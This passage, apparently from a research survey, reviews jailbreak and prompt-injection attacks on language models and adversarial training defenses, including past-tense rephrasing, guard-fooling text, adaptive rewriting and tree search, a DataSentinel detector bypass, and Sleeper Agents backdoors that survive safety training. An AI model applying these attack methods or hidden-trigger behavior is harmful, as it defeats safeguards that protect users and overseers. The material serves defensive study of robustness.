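A model can also fail to refuse attacks that differ very little from its training examples. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion took harmful requests that language models refuse and rephrased them as questions about how people did these things in the past. Models with refusal training often answered the rephrased questions.

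The attack uses no gradient, and putting a request in the past tense keeps most of its meaning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think it works mainly because refusal training rarely includes examples like these. When they fine-tuned a model on past-tense requests paired with refusals, it learned to refuse them. Some models were already fairly robust, such as Llama 3 with a system prompt that encourages refusals. So the models could learn to refuse these requests, but their existing training examples hadn't taught them to.

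The same refusal training does carry over to other languages and to some ways of encoding a request. This seems odd, since a translation changes every word and a change of tense changes only a few. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If they are right, how well training on a fixed collection carries over to a new prompt depends on how similarly the model represents that prompt and those in the collection, which a person can't judge reliably by reading them. StruQ's success against Chinese and Spanish injections is consistent with this hypothesis.

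Adding past-tense requests to the training set closes the gap that the researchers found, but it does not ensure that the model will resist other rewordings. Someone has to think of each rewording before it can be added.

### A guard trained on a list of attack families

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether training on a fixed collection of attacks protects a model against attacks outside it. The paper studies safety guards, which are models that check text before a larger system acts on it. The attacks add text to a harmful request so that the guard's verdict no longer applies to the request. A grammar with choices such as formatting, language and position defines 654 forms of the attack.

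He trained Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters, on some families of attack and held out others, including ones with different formatting and languages. His main method teaches the guard to score a text at least as high as the original guard scores its most harmful part. For comparison, he also tried plain adversarial training, which labels each example as harmful or harmless, and a simple detector that looks for a fixed list of suspicious patterns. The first two columns of results show how often attacks got a harmful request past the guard, counting only requests that it flags without an attack. The last shows how often the guard flagged a harmless text to which an attack had added something harmful:

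| Guard | Families used in training | Held-out families | Harmful addition flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Pattern detector | 0.0% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Kanwat's training method | 1.0–1.8% | 1.2–2.0% | 100% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.9–1.0% | 0.9–1.1% | 8.0–8.6% |

The pattern detector relies only on surface cues. It stops every attack from the families its list covers but fails on held-out families, almost entirely because two of them use languages missing from the list. Kanwat's trained guard does only slightly worse on held-out families than on familiar ones. In a stricter test that also used new filler text, attacks succeeded 75.0% of the time before training and 0.8% to 1.6% of the time after it. Training on a fixed collection can evidently generalize well beyond the exact attacks it contains.

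Plain adversarial training scored best on the held-out families, but the last column suggests that it also taught the guard to ignore text from the point where an attack begins, as Kanwat had worried might happen. The original guard flagged every text with a harmful addition, while the adversarially trained one missed more than nine in ten. As with SecAlign's shortcut, the attack success rate did not reveal the problem.

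Then Kanwat let a program search for attacks on the guard trained with his main method. The program could see the guard's score and query it up to 300 times for each of 50 harmful requests:

| Attack on 50 requests | Original guard | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Every form in the grammar, with new filler text | 50 | 4 |
| Search guided by the guard's score | 50 | 47 |

Training had cut the success rate of attacks from the held-out families to about 1%, but the search still succeeded on 47 of 50 requests. GCG succeeded on all 20 requests that Kanwat tried it on. Between them, the search and GCG succeeded on 49 of the 50 requests.

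In 34 of the 47 successes, the attack used a layout found in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. Kanwat chose to give the held-out families new formatting and new languages, but in the evaluation they had the same layout as most training attacks.

The layout can't fully explain the result, because the exhaustive test of the grammar included it and still succeeded on only 4 requests. Every attack that succeeded in the guided search also drew its filler from a separate set of 500 ordinary user prompts. On 26 of the 47 requests, harmless prompts of this kind were enough without any of the structure that the defense had trained against. About half of the remaining weakness is therefore not specific to the attack in the training set, and comes from the guard being easy to sway with well-chosen text.

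Kanwat is an independent researcher working alone, and the adaptive test covers one small guard. The attacker in that test can also read the guard's exact score, an advantage many real attackers lack. But unlike Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the study combines a full description of the training set with tests of the same model on familiar, held-out and optimized attacks.

### Static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models

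The contrast between prepared and searched attacks also appears in models that companies have put into service. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three models from the AI company Anthropic on 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks passed each request through one of six fixed treatments, such as an encoding or a standard role-play template. In the other attacks, a language model rewrote the request, either once or repeatedly in response to the target's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful:

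| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static treatments | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row understates the success rate of the static attacks, because each of the six treatments counts as a separate attempt, while a whole tree search counts as one. The 80 static successes on Opus 4.8 could cover at most 1.0% of the requests, and the 17 on Fable 5 at most 0.2%, which is still far below the rates for tree search.

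But feedback may matter less than one would expect from the label "adaptive". A single rewrite without feedback works almost as well on Fable 5.1 as tree search does. Even in tree search, more than half of the successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker had much feedback. The successful attacks all used new text that a language model wrote for the particular request. They are closer to the past-tense result than to PGD, since a new rewording is often enough and a long search adds little.

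The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco tested Fable 5.1 against a newer attacker model, which may have been more persuasive.

Franco takes the near-total failure of static attacks as a sign that safety training has largely fixed well-documented vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable guess, but external testing can't confirm it. Anthropic may have trained the models on these templates. Or the models may have become good enough at decoding disguised text to recognize the harmful request and refuse it like any other. A separate filter could also have stopped some of the attacks. All three explanations would produce the same low success rates, but only the first would involve training on a fixed collection.

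Empty replies pose the same problem, because someone who sees only the replies can't tell whether training or some other safeguard produced them. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against the two models, 9.7% and 10.1%.

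The studies of StruQ, SecAlign and Shieldstral can link a model's weaknesses to its training collection, because the researchers knew what the collection contained and could compare the model with an undefended version. The tests of Anthropic's models can't establish that link, but they show that some of the most capable models of 2026 can resist familiar attacks almost perfectly and still regularly fail against new ones.

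### A trigger that no collection contains

In the most extreme case, a red team has almost no chance of collecting the harmful inputs. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created such a case in "Sleeper Agents" (2024) by training language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input and then to pursue a harmful objective. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, this behavior could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, after which they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behavior.

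In the min-max objective, the trigger belongs to the threat model $\mathcal{S}$ but not to the set $\mathcal{A}$ that the training attacks can produce. Collecting more attacks of the usual kinds lowers the loss on $\mathcal{A}$ but leaves the trigger in place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers, too many to find the right one by guessing. If the model behaves normally on all the others, near misses provide no signal to guide a search.

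Hubinger and colleagues' model learned to recognize its triggers more precisely, which is a more extreme version of what happened to Kanwat's adversarially trained guard. Both models improved on the attacks used in training by learning where that training applied, and both stayed unsafe elsewhere. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the harmful behavior into their model, so their experiment is evidence that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden behavior, not that ordinary safety training produces one.

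## Language models trained against automated attackers

Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, an in-loop attacker can search again each time the model improves. But a language model could in principle learn to make that search miss attacks that still work, as image classifiers did with FGSM.

### Inside the training loop

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained one language model to attack another, using a toxicity classifier as the judge. Later systems train the target as well. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe one called AdvGRPO, which works like this:

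1. The attacker, a language model, receives a harmful goal and a general strategy, and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies. In some versions, the attacker reads the reply and tries again in the same conversation, for up to five turns.
3. A judge, here GPT-4.1, scores from 0 to 1 how far the reply achieves the goal. It also scores whether the prompt was coherent and kept to the goal.
4. The program makes several attempts at each goal and updates the attacker so that prompts with above-average scores become more likely.
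5. After ten steps, the program freezes the attacker and trains the target for ten steps, rewarding replies that score low for harm. Then it switches back.

Training also includes harmless requests and rewards the target for answering them helpfully. Otherwise the target could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

An automated attacker in a training loop is usually weaker than a determined attacker. Each search has to be short because the loop repeats it thousands of times. The search also starts from a supplied request, template or strategy, and may never get far from it. A learned attacker's attacks also tend to become less varied, because its training rewards it for repeating whatever worked.

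The judge's mistakes also affect what both models learn. If the judge overlooks some kind of harmful reply, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it, and training never corrects the target for giving it. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, the attacker learns to provoke the harmless ones instead. Nasr and colleagues warn that judge models are vulnerable to adversarial examples and reward hacking. In AdvGRPO's longer conversations, attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule that gives such prompts a score of zero. Another rule gives the target zero if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since such a reply might otherwise get past the judge.

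### R2D2 and the attack it trained on

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained against GCG, the gradient-based attack that tunes a string of tokens. A full GCG search took about 20 minutes per prompt on one A100 processor, which was too slow to repeat for every training example. The developers therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually, an idea they took from fast adversarial training of image classifiers. For each of 500 updates, the program drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five GCG steps on each against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it reset a fifth of the pool.

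Each place in the pool therefore received about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, with resets along the way, whereas a standard GCG attack takes 500 steps on one prompt. Full searches for all 4,000 training examples would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours, compared with 128 for the entire R2D2 run.

GCG looks for a prompt $x$ that makes the model likely to reply with a chosen compliant string $t$. For each attacked prompt, training lowers

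$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a string. The first term makes the compliant string less likely and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. Ordinary training on harmless conversations runs alongside, to keep the model useful.

The natural comparison is Zephyr, which has the same base model and similar training but no attacks. Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size from Meta, went through other safety training. These are attack success rates on HarmBench's standard requests:

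| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG on the model itself | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| GCG on other models, transferred | 78.6% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by a language model | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
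| TAP, tree search by a language model | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

R2D2 resists GCG completely here, and it also gains resistance to attacks quite unlike GCG, such as jailbreaks written by people. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request in ordinary language, lose little of their effectiveness. TAP prompts developed on another model still succeeded against R2D2 66.8% of the time, so the attacker hardly needed R2D2's feedback. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, with GCG succeeding about a third of the time and PAIR and TAP only rarely. A model of R2D2's size can therefore resist rewritten requests better than R2D2 does.

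The *HarmBench* team noticed that R2D2 improved least against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training may need several different attacks. Another part of their results hints at what R2D2 learned. Some of the benchmark's requests come with a passage of context, and these are harder for R2D2 to refuse:

| Attack on requests with context | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 86.0% | 48.0% |
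| GCG on the model itself | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| GCG on other models, transferred | 82.3% | 0.0% |

R2D2 complies with almost half of these requests when they contain no attack string. Adding a string from GCG makes it comply less often, and adding a string tuned on other models stops it from complying at all. Zephyr still complies with most of the requests when these strings are added, so the strings don't make them unintelligible. Most likely, R2D2 refuses because the requests contain an odd string of tokens. This resembles label leaking, in which FGSM's perturbation revealed the correct label. It happened here even though the program kept updating the attacks throughout training, presumably because GCG's strings look alike to the model.

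### A min-max detector that an attacker bypassed

*DataSentinel* (2025) applies the min-max objective to detecting prompt injection. The detector prompts a language model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. If the model instead follows an instruction planted in the text, the key is missing from its answer, and the detector flags the text.

A successful attacker has to get past the detector and also make the application carry out the planted task. The inner maximization therefore looks for a contaminated text $x_c$ that solves

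$$\max_{x_c}\Big[-\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d\Vert x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\,f(s_t\Vert x_c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the detector's language model, $s_d$ is its instruction, and $k$ is the key. The application's model is $f$, the user's instruction is $s_t$, and $y_e$ is the output the attacker wants. The symbol $\Vert$ joins two texts, $\ell$ measures how far an output is from the given string, and $\alpha$ balances the two goals. Training alternates between this search and updates that train the detector to repeat the key on clean text and omit it on contaminated text.

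Solving this problem separately for every combination of user task and planted task would have taken too long, so the developers built every attack from the clean data, a separator, the planted instruction and the planted data, in that order. GCG tuned only the separator, and one separator had to serve all the combinations in a round. The developers acknowledge that this restriction may weaken the attack, but report that the finished detector still caught attacks that optimized the whole text.

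Nasr and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write text that would be placed before the data. The text had to make the application do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, or the reverse, without setting off the detector. The application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense, and the attack bypassed the detector in every case. Accuracy was measured against known answers rather than by a judge, so judge errors can't explain this result.

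The threat model in *DataSentinel* allows this attack, since it lets an attacker change the data in any way. But training had searched only attacks that add a new task at the end, and this one came before the data and redefined the user's task. The first part of the gap $G_t$, the harm that the training attack cannot express, must therefore have been large. GCG may also have searched for separators poorly, but the experiment doesn't test that.

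DataSentinel's failure qualifies Nasr and colleagues' advice to optimize attacks inside the training loop. DataSentinel did optimize attacks during training, but it searched only a tiny part of the attacks its threat model allows. A wider search might not have solved the problem either. Nasr and colleagues note that attacks that only redefine a few terms are very hard to detect, because they leave the form of the output unchanged.

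### How strong learned attackers get

An attacker that writes ordinary language can search a much wider set of attacks than one that varies strings or separators. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained only the attackers, against a frozen GPT-4.1. Their best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could take up to five turns, got GPT-4.1 to comply with 91.0% of HarmBench's standard requests. With the same instructions, it had reached 60.0% before training. A smaller reasoning model, which at first mostly declined to write attacks, improved from 0.5% to 71.0% with single-turn attacks.

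The five-turn attacks also worked on three models that the attacker had not been trained against, with success rates between 82% and 93%. The attacker had evidently learned to exploit weaknesses that many models share. By comparison, a Llama attacker that had merely had its refusals removed succeeded against GPT-4.1 only 11% to 14% of the time.

Attackers trained against a frozen target produce less varied attacks, though. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that an attacker trained this way used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. It kept producing variants of the same kind of request, whatever goal it received, and preserved the goal's intent only about 60% of the time. When the target was trained as well, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

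AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request even though their targets were learning too, so training the target alongside the attacker does not guarantee varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that reward less predictable wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording varied but left the attacker's main strategy unchanged. They think a remedy would have to reward new strategies directly.

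### How safe the trained targets are

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and target. Each round starts from one of 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. As attacker, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. As target, it has to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

They also trained a target on fixed attacks with the same reinforcement-learning method, which gives a rare direct comparison between fixed and in-loop attacks. These are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B on three benchmarks of prepared jailbreaks:

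| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

The model trained on fixed attacks quickly learned to resist almost all of them, but it was less safe than the self-play model on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The two were equally safe on DAN, a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks. The starting requests in self-play came from the WildJailbreak dataset, so the result on that benchmark is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, a modest increase compared with the extra computation PGD needs over FGSM.

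Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that respond to the target, none of which they had used in training. Each cell gives the success rate before and after self-play:

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

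Self-play reduced PAIR's success by 39% to 51%, while R2D2's training had reduced it by only 18%, from a higher starting point. The self-play attacker rewrites requests in ordinary language, much as PAIR does, which may explain the better result. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a long conversation, still beat the trained models most of the time. The self-play attacker writes only one prompt per round, so it could not have produced such an attack.

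Models other than the one used as the judge in training judged the three attacks in the table, and the trained models also improved on benchmarks with predefined labels, so these gains aren't just a product of the training judge.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their own trained targets on prepared attacks. They compare them with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues that trains two separate models. Every target in the table started as Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered:

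| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

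The target trained against the larger attacker was safer on all four benchmarks, which is consistent with the attacker's strength limiting what training can achieve. The AdvGame model did better still on WildJailbreak and DAN but refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that AdvGRPO's weaker result on DAN is due to its narrow range of attacks.

All these attacks were new to AdvGRPO's targets, but nobody had adapted them to those targets. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign had also looked safe against prepared attacks before adaptive attackers broke both. The trained targets in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic deploy.

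### Whether the gradients stop helping

R2D2 is an obvious candidate for gradient masking because GCG, the attack it was trained against, uses the model's own gradients. Against Zephyr, GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time and TAP 83.0%. Against R2D2, GCG succeeded 0.0% of the time and TAP 76.5%. GCG had gone from one of the best attacks available to useless, while harmful prompts remained easy to find. The same happened to FGSM when Andriushchenko and Flammarion's classifier collapsed.

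The resemblance is only partial, because PGD and FGSM search the same set of images, whereas GCG tunes a string and TAP rewrites the request. R2D2 may have become truly robust to added strings while remaining vulnerable to rewritten requests. *HarmBench* reports that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, but that would happen either if few attack strings worked or if the gradients were misleading.

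Transfer attacks exposed the gradient masking in Inception v3, because one-step adversarial images made on another network fooled it more often than images made from its own gradients. R2D2 does not show this pattern. On requests with context, strings tuned on R2D2 itself succeeded 21.0% of the time and transferred strings never succeeded, so R2D2's gradients apparently still helped the attacker somewhat. This is weak evidence against masking, since attacks made on undefended models may transfer poorly to defended ones, as Na and colleagues found with images.

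A gradient-free search for the same kind of string would be a better test. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) came close in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They attacked R2D2 with a gradient-free search and succeeded on all 50 requests they tried. But they also wrote a prompt suited to R2D2's weaknesses, so the success could have come from the prompt, the search or both.

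GCG also worked less well against defended models in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), where a defense only has to stop a model from writing the word "purple". The attack took 100 steps and strings of 20 or 50 tokens on undefended models, but 500 or 1,000 steps and strings of 100 to 300 tokens on models fine-tuned or adversarially trained to avoid the word. An evaluation limited to the original budget would have overstated how well those defenses worked. The extra steps don't prove that the gradients had become misleading, however, because a more robust model also takes longer to break.

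Attacks in embedding space, which change the vectors behind the input tokens, avoid some of GCG's difficulties because the attacker can follow the gradient directly. Schwinn and Geisler used them to re-examine two models with Circuit Breakers:

| Attack in embedding space | Mistral 7B with Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
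| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The original evaluation had seriously underestimated the weakness. But this doesn't show gradient masking, because the improved attack still used gradients, which worked well once the attacker stepped along their signs from a better starting point. The rest of the increase came from drawing 20 replies per request, which gave the attacker more chances. Circuit Breakers also doesn't train against an attacker, so it can't be an example of a model learning to spoil an attack.

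The improved attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on newer defenses, where embedding-space attacks without an added restriction "essentially always succeed against all methods". Such unrestricted attacks therefore can't rank defenses, but they can expose a faulty evaluation, because if one fails, the search has probably gone wrong. Schwinn and Geisler recommend them as a sanity check. Running one on R2D2 would show whether that model's gradients can still guide an attack.

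### Whether a learned attacker runs out of reward

A learned attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, but it does need some of its attempts to do better than others. In AdvGRPO, the weight that attempt $g$ receives in the attacker's update depends on its score $r^{(g)}$ compared with the other attempts at the same goal:

$$\hat A^{(g)}=\frac{r^{(g)}-\mu}{\sigma+\kappa}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts, and one scores 0.8 while the others score 0. The successful prompt gets a weight of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the attacker learns to write more prompts like the successful one. If all eight score 0, every weight is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of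 eight would contain no success.

The attacker can still learn from the judge's separate score for the prompt. But that score rewards prompts for being coherent and keeping to the goal, and a prompt can do both yet fail every time.

A target could cut off the attacker's reward by refusing everything. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a bonus for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and an equal penalty for the opposite. If half of the requests are harmful, a target that always refuses averages zero on this part of the reward, while one that always responds correctly gets the full bonus every time. This doesn't always prevent excessive refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B trained without first writing out hidden reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that were worded suspiciously, down from 98.4% before training. With hidden reasoning, it answered 93.6%.

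But rewarding helpfulness doesn't rule out a degenerate solution in which the target scores well on both safety and helpfulness by refusing whatever resembles this attacker's usual prompts and answering everything else.

The closest evidence comes from a run in which AdvGRPO's attacker had no training before it met the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target then dominates, because turning away weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Most attacks fail, so the target's own reward hardly varies either, and it too has little to learn from. They compared such targets with targets that had faced a pretrained attacker, over three runs each:

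| Attacker at the start | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 1.9% ± 0.6 |
| Not pretrained | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |

Attacks succeeded more often on all four benchmarks when the target had trained against the weaker attacker. With three runs and such large standard deviations, no single difference is conclusive, but all four are in the same direction. As with FGSM, a target can do very well against its training attack because the attack is weak. This attacker was weak from the start, whereas FGSM became weak through training.

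Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee that seems to rule out such failures. They treat training as a zero-sum game and show that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the target's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the judge. The target can always earn zero by refusing, so at equilibrium it averages at least zero. If some prompt earned the target less than zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

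The guarantee therefore assumes an attacker that would find any prompt better than its current ones, which is as demanding as solving the inner maximization exactly. Liu and colleagues concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Scores can also level off without an equilibrium if the attacker stops learning for lack of reward. AdvGRPO's rewards settled after about 500 steps, but we can't tell from the curves alone whether training had reached an equilibrium or the attacker had stopped learning.

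There is no direct evidence that a language model weakens a learned attacker. In their main results, neither team compares early and late versions of the attacker on the original target, or tests the finished target against a new attacker trained against it with a much larger budget.

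## Cheap attacks that gave wider robustness

A training attack can use little computation without being weak. FGSM saves computation by taking a single step, while several training methods for language models save it by changing where the attack searches, shortening the string it searches for, or skipping the search. Some of the resulting models withstood attacks that took far more computation than the ones they were trained on.

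### Attacks on embeddings

Attacks in embedding space avoid GCG's slow search over tokens, so trainers can afford to repeat them at every update. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models against small changes to the embeddings. For a harmful request with tokens $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the attack replaces each embedding $E(v_i)$ with $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, where $\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$. It takes ten steps that make a chosen harmful reply $\hat y$ more likely:

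$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

Their first method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), then lowers

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

$y$ is a refusal, $x_u$ is an ordinary request, and $y_u$ is a helpful answer. Training makes the refusal more likely under attack and the harmful reply less likely, while the last term keeps the model useful. In early experiments, the term for the harmful reply tended to dominate and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so the team limited how far training could push that term.

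Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It minimizes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\text{orig}}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

where $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has moved the model toward the refusal and away from the harmful reply. Because $h$ has a fixed target, training stops pushing once the gap is large enough.

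One embedding attack takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, while the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each prompt take 2,570, about 128 times as many. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's whole training run took at least 299 times as much computation as theirs. The ratio for a single attack is more reliable, because the 299 figure assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight prompts each.

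Most of the vectors that this attack can reach don't belong to any token, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. But the attack doesn't cover everything a text attack can do. The team capped each change at between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding, and the embeddings of different tokens usually lie further apart than that. The attack therefore usually can't swap one word for another, and it can't add words at all, whereas GCG adds a string and PAIR rewrites the request.

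### How far the robustness carried over

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests, so a single request is worth 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of harmless requests, worded like those in HarmBench, that each model answered:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
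| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Training never included a GCG string, yet GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model. On Zephyr, CAT also defended against PAIR far better than R2D2, which was trained against real token strings and used much more compute. When the team fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, or one request. The gain therefore came from the low-compute attack rather than the extra training to refuse.

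CAT was weakest against PAIR, where it didn't help Phi-3-Mini at all and helped Mistral only slightly. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, later ran CAT on models of their own choice and also found that its effect on PAIR varied by model. On their Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded 45.7% of the time after CAT and 43.4% after ordinary refusal training on the same data, so perturbing the embeddings didn't help. On Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, CAT cut PAIR's success roughly in half compared with refusal training. GCG's success fell by more than half on all three models. This confirmation from another team is useful, although Yu and colleagues were testing CAT as a competitor to their own method.

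Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the gradient-free attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used to break R2D2. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none against the versions trained with CAT or CAPO. However, Xhonneux and colleagues used the attack's published settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues had written a prompt specifically for R2D2, and an attacker who did the same for a CAT-trained model might do better.

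Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these results. When the team removed the limit on the size of the embedding changes, the attack drove its loss to zero on every model, so the gradients could still guide an attack. Within the limit used in training, the trained models were more robust than the originals.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text. It studies simplified transformers and derives an upper bound on their error under attacks on the input tokens. The bound falls as the radius of the embedding attacks used in training grows. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger radius made models more robust but less useful, which limits how far it can be raised in practice.

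### A single step in embedding space

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the direct counterpart of FGSM. They trained Gemma 2B with CAPO against one full-size step instead of ten smaller ones:

| Change from the original Gemma 2B, in points | Ten steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | −52.5 | −62.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | −2.6 | −4.6 |
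| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | −4.4 | −5.0 |

The one-step model was at least as robust to GCG and slightly less capable. The difference in robustness comes from four requests out of 40, so it isn't evidence that one step is better. Still, the result shows that single-step training can protect a language model against an attack that needs thousands of passes.

This is still only one model and one test attack. Testing for catastrophic overfitting would take a ten-step embedding attack on the one-step model, and GCG isn't a substitute. The small radius may also have helped, since FGSM training on CIFAR-10 is stable too when the radius is small enough.

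### What the training cost in usefulness

The CAT models' MMLU scores fell modestly, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. Their conversational ability declined more. On MT-Bench, which rates answers out of ten, Zephyr fell from 7.28 to 5.51 and Mistral from 6.74 to 5.81.

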